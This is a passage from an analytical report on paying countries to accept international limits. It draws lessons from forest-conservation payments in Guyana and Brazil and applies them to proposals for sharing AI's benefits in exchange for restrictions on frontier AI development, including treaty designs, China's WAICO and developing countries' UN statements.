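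Gold prices had risen sharply after the financial crisis, and tree loss rose with them in the synthetic Guyana but stayed roughly level in the real one. Roopsind and his colleagues estimate that the agreement reduced tree cover loss by 35 per cent between 2010 and 2015 and avoided 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The full $250 million works out at about $20 for each tonne avoided, four times the agreed price, because the formula also paid Guyana for not clearing forest that would have stayed standing anyway.

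After the payment period ended in 2015, tree loss more than doubled, and in 2016 it exceeded the loss in the synthetic Guyana. Roopsind suspects that the end of the payments contributed. Guyana's forestry commission disputes the rise. Using its own, sharper satellite images, it found that deforestation had stayed low. It also points out that the study's data include trees killed by storms or drought as well as those people cut down, and a severe El Niño was damaging South American forests at the time.

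Both sets of data show low losses in 2018, when Norway was still not paying for new results, so the end of payment is unlikely to have caused a lasting surge in clearing. There is better evidence that the agreement reduced clearing while it lasted, but it isn't clear how. The economist Tim Laing told Mongabay that Guyana had spent little of the money during those years. By January 2024 the fund had paid out only about $70 million of the $150 million it had received, according to Mongabay (2025).

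The prospect of payment may have been enough to make Guyana's government more careful about mining. Private businesses kept at least 99 per cent of the net revenue from the country's gold and timber, so even a modest payment could bring the treasury more than destroying the forest would. The miners did not share the treasury's interest in keeping the forest, and a government has to be willing to act against them.

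Guyana later found other buyers. It received 33 million carbon credits for 2016 to 2020, the years just after Norway's payment period, according to REDD-Monitor's *Crooked Carbon Business*. The crediting rules did not require Guyana to adopt any new policies. The oil company Hess, which had a stake in Guyana's offshore fields, agreed in 2022 to buy credits for at least $750 million, far more than Norway had offered.

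### Brazil's Amazon Fund

Brazil's state development bank set up the Amazon Fund in 2008 to receive donations for reducing deforestation, with Norway as its main donor. Brazil's Amazon forests hold about 47 billion tonnes of carbon, but donors would mainly reward the country for slowing deforestation, as *Indigenous Lands, Protected Areas, and Slowing Climate Change* explains.

The fund's first reference level was the average area Brazil cleared each year from 1996 to 2005, about 1.95 million hectares. In 2010 Brazil cleared about 700,000 hectares, or 1.25 million fewer. At 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare and $5 a tonne, as in Guyana, that reduction would have justified donations of $2.3 billion. Norway gave about $1.2 billion over the fund's first ten years, so in practice the donors' budgets limited the payments.

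This reference level was also generous. Before the fund had paid for anything, Brazil had cut clearing by more than half between 2004 and 2008 by using satellites to catch illegal loggers, creating protected areas and restricting credit to offenders. The donations rewarded a policy that Brazil had already chosen and helped keep it going.

In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro abolished the committees that ran the Amazon Fund, and Norway and Germany stopped paying. Forest clearing in the Brazilian Amazon rose to about 1.3 million hectares in 2021, the most in 15 years. Clearing had begun to rise before the suspension, and Bolsonaro, who had campaigned against environmental enforcement, did not change his mind under the threat of losing the money. The lost donations were therefore more a result of his policy than a cause of the clearing.

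Brazil's supreme court ordered the government to restart the fund in 2022, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva did so on his first day in office in January 2023. Norway resumed its support and other donors joined. By November 2026 deforestation had fallen 70 per cent in four years, to its lowest level since measurements began, and Norway promised another NOK 600 million, or about $60 million (Ministry of Climate and Environment, *Norway provides NOK 600 Million to Brazil for historic low deforestation*, 2026). The fund had offered both presidents money for saving the forest, so it was the election that made the difference.

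### The Tropical Forest Forever Facility

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF), which Brazil launched at the 2025 climate conference in Belém, would pay countries for forest that is still standing, without estimating how much they would otherwise have cleared. At full size it could pay about $4 billion a year for more than a billion hectares in over 70 countries, according to Energi og Klima's *Milliarder til verdens regnskoger*. That is about $4 a hectare. A country would qualify only if it cleared less than 0.5 per cent of its forest a year (Climate Funds Update, 2026). At least a fifth of the money would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

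For each hectare cleared, the country would lose that year's payment on at least 100 hectares. A country with 10 million hectares of forest that cleared none would receive $40 million. If it cleared 0.1 per cent, or 10,000 hectares, it would lose the payment on a million hectares and receive $36 million. Each hectare cleared would therefore cost the government $400 that year and $4 in each later year. This may be enough to discourage clearing for poor cattle pasture, but a gold mine or an oil palm plantation can earn far more.

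Under a common rate, governments gain nothing by exaggerating their baselines. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research favours the model partly for this reason, according to Plans for the Planet's *First TFFF pledges since COP30 but the UK keeps things interesting*. But a common rate also pays for remote forest that nobody was about to clear, the problem that Engel and colleagues found with low, uniform rates. Guyana would finally earn something for its past restraint, but much of the money would not change anyone's behaviour.

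The facility would raise money by investing what it borrows. The plan is for governments to lend $25 billion at low interest and private investors $100 billion at market rates. A fund in Luxembourg would invest all of it, largely in the bonds of developing countries. The fund would pay its lenders first, and the forest countries would share what was left, as the Norwegian government's *Norway joins Brazil in leading innovative rainforest fund* explains.

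Suppose the private investors receive 5 per cent and the governments 4 per cent, so that the fund owes $6 billion in interest each year. Ignoring running costs and defaults, the payment for a billion hectares would depend on the fund's own return:

| Return on $125 billion | Income | Left after interest | Payment per hectare |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8% | $10 billion | $4 billion | $4.00 |
| 7% | $8.75 billion | $2.75 billion | $2.75 |
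| 6% | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.50 |
| 5% | $6.25 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 |

The main financial criticism is that forest payments depend on this narrow margin, which exists because the fund would buy riskier bonds than its own lenders would accept. In a debt crisis, borrowers could default and the payments could stop just when forest countries were short of money and most tempted to clear land. Global Forest Coalition's *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026) also objects to the facility's dependence on private investors and poor countries' debt. Some countries would pay high interest on these bonds while receiving money for their forests.

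Fundraising has been slow. The facility launched with more than $5.5 billion in announced funding, but only Brazil and Indonesia had committed large sums, $1 billion each, according to REDD-Monitor's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility has raised just over US$2 billion*. Indonesia is waiting for Brazil to pay first (Carbon Brief, *Forest funding pledges fall short*, 2026). Britain announced a £400 million loan in September 2026 (WRI, *UK Invests in Tropical Forest Forever Facility, Boosting Momentum*, 2026). In November, the Netherlands confirmed up to $500 million over ten years, and Canada offered up to C$560 million over four years (Government of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney announces Canada’s landmark contribution*, 2026).

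By 18 November pledges to the Tropical Forest Forever Facility had reached about $8.4 billion, including up to $3 billion from Norway. Norway will lend only if governments raise at least $10 billion by the end of 2026, its own share is no more than a fifth, the risk is acceptable and its parliament approves (Norway's Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)*). The other pledges total about $5.4 billion, and would have to reach $8 billion for the fund to have $10 billion with a fifth of it from Norway.

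Brazil now presents a $50 billion fund as the first stage, with $10 billion from governments and charities and $40 billion from private investors. At the same interest rates and an 8 per cent return, the fund would have $1.6 billion a year to distribute, enough to pay $4 a hectare on 400 million hectares. The first payments are unlikely before 2028.

### Annual payments and broken promises

The $3.6 billion that Ecuador wanted would yield $180 million a year at 5 per cent. Suppose donors had kept the capital and, from 2011, paid Ecuador this income at the end of each year that the oil stayed in the ground. By the time drilling began in 2016, they would have paid $900 million for five years without drilling and still had the $3.6 billion. If they had handed over the capital at the start, they would have had only a claim to a refund. With annual payments, each new president would also have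 stood to lose the next year's payment by drilling, instead of inheriting a promise after an earlier government had spent the money.

Annual payment also gives the owner some protection, because a country with a standing forest still has what the donor wants, whereas Ukraine had given up its warheads. Indonesia used this position in 2021, when it ended a forest agreement with Norway because a first payment of about $56 million had not arrived. Norway paid the money after the two countries signed a new agreement in 2022. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022), in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, had calculated that, at the agreed $5 a tonne, Indonesia's ban on new forest concessions had avoided emissions worth far more than Norway's proposed payment.

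A donor that stops an annual payment saves money but does not bring back the forest, as Norway found in Brazil. The payment also has to stay attractive compared with the income a country gives up. At $60 a barrel, $180 million a year is less than a fifth of what Ecuador's oil block brings in before costs, and a government under pressure could still drill. Norway's price of $5 a tonne did not rise with the price of gold, so Guyana's reward for keeping its forest stayed the same when mining became more profitable.

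## Offers to share the benefits of AI

Guyana and Brazil offered donors something that already existed, a forest they had not cut down. Most countries have no frontier AI programme to stop, so by accepting limits on frontier AI they would mainly give up the option of developing it later. Several proposals would compensate them with a share of AI's benefits as well as money.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. According to the report, UN bodies mostly treat benefit sharing as development policy, while American officials have promoted access to American AI to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. Benefit sharing is a side payment only if the recipient has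 to agree to something in return.

### Computing power, access and money

Dennis and colleagues distinguish between sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, and money earned from AI. Each of these groups includes things that a giver can take back and things that it can't:

| What a country receives | Who could pay | Can the giver take it back? | Main security risk |
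|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Governments, charities, cloud companies | Yes, at any time | Training dangerous models, though the provider can check |
| Chips | The same | Not without the country's help | Training dangerous models unseen |
| Data and skills | Governments, companies, universities | No | Low for general skills, higher for frontier methods |
| AI run on a company's servers | The company or a government | Yes, at any time | Misuse, which the company can monitor |
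| Open-weight models | The developer | No | Misuse that nobody can monitor or stop |
| Money or company shares | AI companies or governments that tax them | Future payments, but not shares already given | Low, though money can buy chips |

Computing power is the hardest of the resources to obtain. Frontier AI needs specialised chips that very few companies can make, and the United States and China control far more of these chips than any other country. Governments could pool computing power, as European countries pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, or help developers in poorer countries rent it over the internet. They are less likely to buy chips for other states, because the leading countries are competing to accumulate chips themselves.

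A benefit that the donor can withdraw protects the donor if the recipient breaks the agreement, but puts the recipient at risk if the donor breaks it. For example, a donor might offer a country either $50 million worth of chips that last five years or cloud computing worth $10 million a year. If the country takes the chips and breaks the agreement after two years, it keeps the remaining three years of use, worth about $30 million. If it takes the cloud computing, it loses that amount when the agreement ends, even if the donor is the one who broke it.

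Computing power is also of little use without engineers, data and electricity. Donors cannot withdraw training, but a country can still lose the benefit if the people trained move abroad. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there in 2022. In 2023 only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online.

A country with access to finished AI systems does not have to pay to develop its own. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of the average monthly income in low-income countries. Governments could subsidise such services, as donors do with vaccines, or companies could charge less in poorer countries. Dennis and colleagues doubt that companies will cut prices much further, because some were already losing money and because customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get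 the lower price.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter dangerous requests and cut off a user. If it releases the model's weights instead, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify the model, and the company can't recall it, which is the advantage of open weights for the recipient.

Money is the most flexible benefit because a country can spend it on AI or on clinics. The Windfall Clause, a proposal from 2019, would have AI companies promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Suppose world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is 1 per cent of that, or $1.2 trillion, and a company promises a fifth of anything above it. The company would owe $60 billion on profits of $1.5 trillion and nothing on profits of $1.1 trillion. OpenAI had a related arrangement that capped investors' returns and assigned any excess to a non-profit organisation,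 but it dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend more on foreign aid, or set up an international fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. Voters may not agree to either. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries met the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income, and total aid fell by almost a quarter in 2025.

Some sharing may also be redundant, because markets are already spreading AI. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and a government that can download one for free gains little from a promise of access to a similar one. To work as a side payment, an offer has to include something the country could not otherwise get, such as computing power it cannot afford or models that companies are withholding from the public.

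### Benefit sharing and power sharing

A country offering compensation usually wants to help the recipient without strengthening a potential rival. The United States, for example, could offer models one to three generations behind its best, or narrow models built for medicine or logistics. It could also provide computing power that is technically restricted to running existing models, not training new ones. These offers would count as benefit sharing because they would improve life in the recipient country without greatly changing its strength relative to the United States.

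Sharing power would go further than sharing benefits. It could mean giving other countries unmonitored use of the most capable models, military technology, or a vote on how the leading country develops and uses its next system. The two overlap, since a very large and irrevocable payment also makes a country more powerful.

The distinction matters most for countries that could build frontier AI themselves. If the United States asked China to stop developing frontier AI and offered cheap AI services in return, China would be giving up its own programme to depend on a rival that could cut off those services. China would probably also want some control over the American programme. But power sharing can spread the capabilities that an agreement is meant to restrict, much as sharing fuel-making technology did under the NPT.

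Negotiators could try to make promises more credible by moving in small, reversible steps, or by having each side place valuable assets with a third party, who would give them to the other side if their owner cheated. Both methods depend on other countries still being able to punish a cheat. If advanced AI made one country so strong that it no longer needed anyone's cooperation, it could stop paying without consequence. The others would have nothing left to withhold, like Ukraine after it gave up its last nuclear warheads.

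### Proposals that combine benefits with limits

These four proposals for international agreements on AI exist only as papers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an alliance led by the United States and other democracies, modeled on Atoms for Peace. Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement (2025) would be the equivalent of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the strictest design, which is meant to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people at every mental task.

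| Proposal | What a developing country would have to do | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Regulate frontier AI, submit to reviews, and help keep high-risk AI from non-members | Access to chips, plus a choice of AI services, computing power, training or cash |
| Belfield | Adopt certified regulation of frontier AI | Permission to import advanced chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Have large models audited, and monitor chips and cloud customers | Lower risk from AI |
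| Scher and colleagues | Stop large training runs, restrict AI research, and put all but small groups of chips under inspection | Permission to buy and use chips for approved purposes |

Of the four proposals, only O'Keefe's includes a definite duty to pay. Countries that would gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others, especially poorer members. Recipients could choose among subsidised AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe sets no sum or formula, and admits that nobody yet knows what a fair and attractive arrangement would look like, so the promise is about as vague as that in Article IV of the NPT. But he wants recipients to lead the drafting of the arrangement, partly because many developing countries feel that the IAEA gave them less help than they were promised.

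In return, members would apply common safety standards to frontier AI developed or used on their territory. The standards would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, so a country with no frontier developers would have little to regulate at first. But it would have to help prevent non-members from obtaining dangerous models, by tightening security and controlling exports of chips, large amounts of cloud computing and high-risk models. International experts and other members would review its compliance, and it could lose access to frontier hardware and software if it did not comply.

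The threat of exclusion depends on the chip supply chain, to which the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value. China is trying to build its own supply chain and offers technology with fewer conditions, which would give a dissatisfied country an alternative. O'Keefe also warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the shared chips and models. He wants benefits that strengthen a country yet remain safe if it leaves, but does not yet know how to design them.

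Belfield's proposal offers countries only access to chips. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. A certified developing country could buy chips but would still have to pay for them, like the buyers of reactors under the NPT. The United States already restricts chip exports, so part of the system needed to enforce this exists. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips many countries could import, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

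Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would regulate the training of AI models that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations in training. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set this threshold and audit the models above it. Governments would have to pause a project if the institutes found its risk unacceptable. Governments would also have to allow inspections and make cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much computing each one uses. The treaty would need both the United States and China as members.

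In their review of earlier proposals, Scholefield and colleagues call benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining, but their list of recommended provisions includes neither. One plan they discuss, by Robert Trager and others, would certify countries that meet international standards and require them to restrict trade in AI products with countries that don't. This restriction resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Without such a provision, a developing country would join mainly for its own gain from safer AI elsewhere (V in the acceptance condition).

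How much a country would give up depends heavily on the threshold, which ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations in the proposals reviewed. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, they could reach the lowest threshold in about 18 hours and the highest in about 20 years. The lowest threshold would therefore affect a well-equipped university, while the highest would affect only very large projects.

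### What the superintelligence agreement leaves other states

Scher and colleagues propose banning new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A country could train smaller models without approval and keep using existing AI, including more powerful models trained before the agreement. The limits might last for decades.

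Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Suppose a government buys 160 H100s for about $5 million to build models in local languages. Training on them could reach the approval threshold in less than a day and the level at which training is banned in about ten weeks. The government would have to register the chips within 120 days, give two weeks' notice before moving them, and switch them off if inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used. The technical body that runs the agreement could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine, but the United States or China could veto them.

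Unlike the NPT, the agreement would put the same limit on every member, so neither the United States nor China could keep the restricted technology for itself. But those two countries would initially be the only members of the council that governs the agreement. Other countries could attend some of its discussions if invited, and might gain seats later. The council's members would pay the regular budget, so a poor country would not have to pay dues to fund the inspections, but it would not receive any money for what it gave up.

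Members could normally buy AI chips from one another. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's unanimous approval, because a country could otherwise join, build factories and then withdraw. Suppliers under the NPT restrict enrichment technology for a similar reason. A developing country that joined in the hope of entering the chip industry might therefore be able to buy chips but not the equipment to make them.

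Members would normally refuse to supply non-members with chips or the equipment to make them. Non-members could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually take direct action to disrupt the project. Staying out would not restore the freedom a country had before the agreement. Because a country would lose so much by staying out, it might join without any payment and still be worse off than it would have been with no agreement.

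Scher and colleagues favor such severe limits because they believe that superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction, and that a single project anywhere would be enough. If they are right, every country gains enormously from the limits. But a government that thinks the danger is remote would see mainly the lost growth, and would get no compensation for it under this design.

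### The UN's proposed fund

Governments and international bodies have begun offering benefits without requiring limits on frontier AI. This makes an offer easier to accept, but the giver has no claim against a recipient that later develops a dangerous system.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund to help developing countries acquire AI skills, data and computing power, with a target of $3 billion. Dennis and colleagues cite a forecast that a leading developer might spend $1 billion on computing for a single training run by 2027, so the fund would cover the computing for about three such runs. Contributions would be voluntary.

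The UN could not easily offer this money in exchange for restraint, because it has no agreement on frontier AI for recipients to join. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in July 2026, but Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that neither the Dialogue nor the UN's other AI initiatives can produce binding regulation. He adds that governments are not discussing a UN treaty on AI.

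Smaller programmes are already funded. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million (about $100 million) to AI for development in Africa. Dennis and colleagues recommend expanding low-risk help of this kind now, especially internet infrastructure and AI tools for health, farming and education. Such help is worthwhile whether or not anyone ever negotiates limits, so it would be a poor thing to threaten to withdraw.

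### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that promotes cooperation on AI for the benefit of all humanity. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

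The 37 signatories are mostly developing countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 13 in Africa and five in Latin America and the Caribbean. The signatories include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa, as well as Russia.

According to Magliveras's article-by-article review, the WAICO agreement covers only civilian AI, and its purposes include narrowing the gap between countries in access to AI and addressing AI's risks together. WAICO would train people, encourage open-source development, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and help members coordinate their rules and technical standards. None of these functions entitles a member to a fixed amount of money, computing power or access to AI, or limits frontier AI development.

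Members would have to pay WAICO annual dues. These would follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and could take account of how rich each country is. WAICO could also accept donations from governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The size of its budget will depend on rules that its council has yet to adopt.

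Any state may apply, and the agreement sets no political or technical criteria. A member can leave on a year's notice. The council decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise, two-thirds of all members must be present, and two-thirds of those voting must agree. If all 37 signatories joined, 25 could hold a meeting and 17 votes could decide a matter. These rules give China no veto, so on paper a developing country would have more say than it would under Scher and colleagues' council.

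However, the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. WAICO could start work with China and two other members, long before most signatories had a vote. Magliveras considers its future uncertain unless membership then grows substantially.

The clearest benefit so far is a promise from China rather than WAICO. At the conference that opened the day after the signing, President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If those 1,000 places a year were split evenly among WAICO's other 36 signatories, each country would get about 28.

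The agreement does not require members to buy Chinese AI or to avoid American AI. China may still gain customers and influence, because it is by far the strongest AI developer among the signatories and the most likely supplier on a platform that matches supply with demand. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and asks whether members will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. That would depend more on whose systems members buy than on the text of the agreement.

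### American exports and Pax Silica

The United States is more open about wanting sales. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, that set up a programme for companies to offer complete packages of chips, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The companies name the countries they want to sell to, and the government can back selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

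A developing country pays for such a package, perhaps with an American loan, and does not have to promise anything about developing frontier AI. The loan is a benefit only if it is cheaper than the country's other options. The same is true of the climate loans that donors count at face value. The American export credit agency, EXIM, had previously provided little financing for AI exports. Dennis and colleagues report that it approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023.

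Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, involves political alignment as well as trade. In its founding declaration, signatories commit to work together on secure supplies of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and to protect sensitive technology from countries they distrust. Japan, South Korea and Australia were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. None of these four has signed the WAICO agreement. The declaration does not promise poorer members specific amounts of money, chips or AI access. A country with minerals to sell or a large market has more to bargain with than one that needs help and has little to offer.

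Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful countries could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones. A government that runs its hospitals and tax office on American or Chinese AI would find switching expensive, even if it promised nothing when it bought the system. The supplier could later continue service only if the government accepted limits on AI, much as Canada told South Korea in 1975 that it would sell a reactor only if South Korea ratified the NPT.

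## Whether developing countries would accept limits on frontier AI in return

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for restraint close to what the treaty proposals describe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026).

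Amodei and Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

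### What developing countries asked for

At the UN General Assembly's annual debate that same week, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Developing countries mostly wanted access to AI, the capacity to build and use it, and a say in the rules.

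Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technology, as Jahangir and Hendrix report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, supported the UN's proposed fund for building AI capacity and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also mentioned Africa's minerals and wanted more of the processing and technological development to happen on the continent. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, went further and defended every nation's right to develop its own models.

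The most common demand was for a say in the rules. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Lamola asked for an African stake in making them. The Congolese foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

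Nigeria was more hostile than Pakistan to slowing AI down. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council that people must keep control over how fast AI's capabilities grow, but warned that a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace and held others back (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," and attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between countries. He also asked for climate finance on the basis of "equity and shared responsibility rather than charity" (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). A government that sees climate finance this way would probably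 also see payment for AI limits as a debt.

Speeches are weak evidence of what a government would accept in a negotiation, and none of these speakers said how much they would want in return for limits. The differences between their demands still matter, because donors can pay for access and capacity but can grant a say only by giving up some of their own control. Donors can't satisfy a demand to build frontier models while also banning them.

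### The right to build and the wait for better models

Limits on frontier AI would take away a country's right to build frontier models and delay the arrival of better models from abroad. Few developing countries could use that right any time soon, since a single leading training run may cost $1 billion in computing alone. India might, as might some countries that could attract foreign investors. The right has almost no economic value for Barbados, though its government may still dislike a permanent division based on which countries are allowed to build frontier models.

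The delay would affect every country. A clinic that would have had a much better diagnostic model in 2029 might have to wait until 2032. People who never use AI could also miss out on treatments it would have helped researchers find. Amodei told the Security Council about a newly discovered molecular machine that might lead to a new way of editing genes.

The wait might be shorter than it first appears. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computing power would not stop progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. In much of Africa, unreliable electricity and poor internet connections also limit the use of existing models, so for several years countries there might benefit more from improvements to their power supply than from more advanced AI.

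A country's decision to sign has little effect on this delay. If the United States and China stop training larger models, Bangladesh will wait longer for better models whether or not it signs. By signing, it gives up only the right to build such models itself and takes on some duties, such as monitoring chips. B in the acceptance condition is therefore small for Bangladesh, even if it loses a great deal from the limits as a whole. A payer that only wanted its signature could offer very little. Under the fairness argument, Bangladesh should be compensated for the whole delay, because others imposed it.

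### Whose consent matters

An agreement fails if a company can move a banned training run to a country outside it. That country would need many advanced chips, plenty of electricity and a government willing to allow the project. Finke considers a non-member that acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. He recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Members would then have time to respond before the non-member caught up.

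Malaysia's consent would matter because it already hosts many large data centres. Its foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, told the Assembly that developing countries should not just house data centres while others make the decisions, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He also objected that data centres use local water, energy and land while most of the profit goes abroad. India has data centres too, along with many engineers and developers of its own models.

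Minerals give a country limited control over frontier AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but the metal goes mainly into batteries, and chips need very little of it. An embargo would hurt car and phone makers long before it stopped a training run. The country is better placed to use its cobalt to bargain for factories and power stations.

The consent of countries like Barbados would mainly add legitimacy, since they are not likely sites for a frontier project. Their signatures would make it harder for a country with large data centres to justify staying out, and would make sanctions against it look less like an attempt by the leading powers to keep AI for themselves. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and the governments that host them control the brakes. She wants the UN to make sure that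 the rest of the world is not simply the track for the race.

If payments depended on how much computing a country could host, governments would have a reason to build data centres just to collect the money. Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23 gave factories a similar incentive to produce more of it. The payers could count only capacity that existed before a cut-off date, as the Multilateral Fund does, but they would have to choose the date before negotiations made it obvious that capacity would earn money.

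### What the wait might cost

Suppose a country has an economy of $500 billion and the limits cut its growth by 0.5 percentage points a year. It loses $2.5 billion in the first year, $5 billion in the second and $25 billion in the tenth, for a ten-year total of about $137 billion. This estimate ignores all other growth and counts a dollar in year ten as equal to a dollar today.

The 0.5 points is only an assumption, and published estimates do not establish the right figure. Dunya News reported an IMF estimate that AI could, under the right conditions, make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4 per cent larger over a decade, or about 0.4 points a year if spread evenly. The limits would leave existing AI in place, so they would probably remove only part of this gain.

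| Growth lost each year | Loss in year ten | Loss over ten years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 points, a quarter of the IMF's estimate | $5 billion | $27.5 billion |
| 0.4 points, all of the IMF's estimate | $20 billion | $110 billion |
| 0.5 points | $25 billion | $137.5 billion |
| 2 points | $100 billion | $550 billion |

The World Bank has been far more optimistic, saying that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they fix their shortages of electricity, internet connections and skills. If that means a century of growth at 2 per cent a year, the $500 billion economy would reach $3.6 trillion in ten years instead of about $610 billion. Losing that extra growth would cost it about $3 trillion in the tenth year alone, which is more than anyone would pay a single country in a year.

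Estimates of lost growth vary so widely that a treaty could hardly promise, as the Montreal Protocol did, to cover the "agreed" cost. Economists would be guessing how useful an unbuilt model would have been, whereas engineers can price a new filling machine for a refrigerator factory. A government could choose the most optimistic forecast as its baseline, much as Guyana's government did for its forest. However, the largest estimates assume extremely capable AI. AI that could do a century's work in a decade would probably also be more dangerous, so a government that expects such large gains also has more reason to want limits.

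Ending the limits early would reduce the loss. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify the conditions for resuming development safely. The example below uses the 0.5-point assumption and counts losses over ten years. In the example, once the limits end, the country either returns to its old growth rate and stays permanently behind, or catches up as fast as it fell behind.

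| How long the limits last | Country stays behind | Country catches up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three years | $67.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Five years | $100 billion | $62.5 billion |
| Ten years | $137.5 billion | $137.5 billion |

AI development could plausibly catch up quickly after the limits end if the agreement caps only computing power, because researchers would keep improving algorithms in the meantime. Finke warns that developers who expected the limits to expire could also spend that time preparing a burst of larger projects. This would shorten the delay for users but defeat part of the purpose of the limits.

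Under Finke's scheme, a country could not be sure that the limits would end on time, because the organisation's conditions might take years to meet. If the limits were equally likely to last three years, after which the country would catch up, or the full ten, its expected loss would be $80 billion. That is more than three times what it would expect to lose if the limits were certain to end after three years. Yearly payments that continued until the limits ended would protect it from part of this risk. They would also give the payers a reason not to prolong the limits needlessly.

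### Chinese models and the supply of chips

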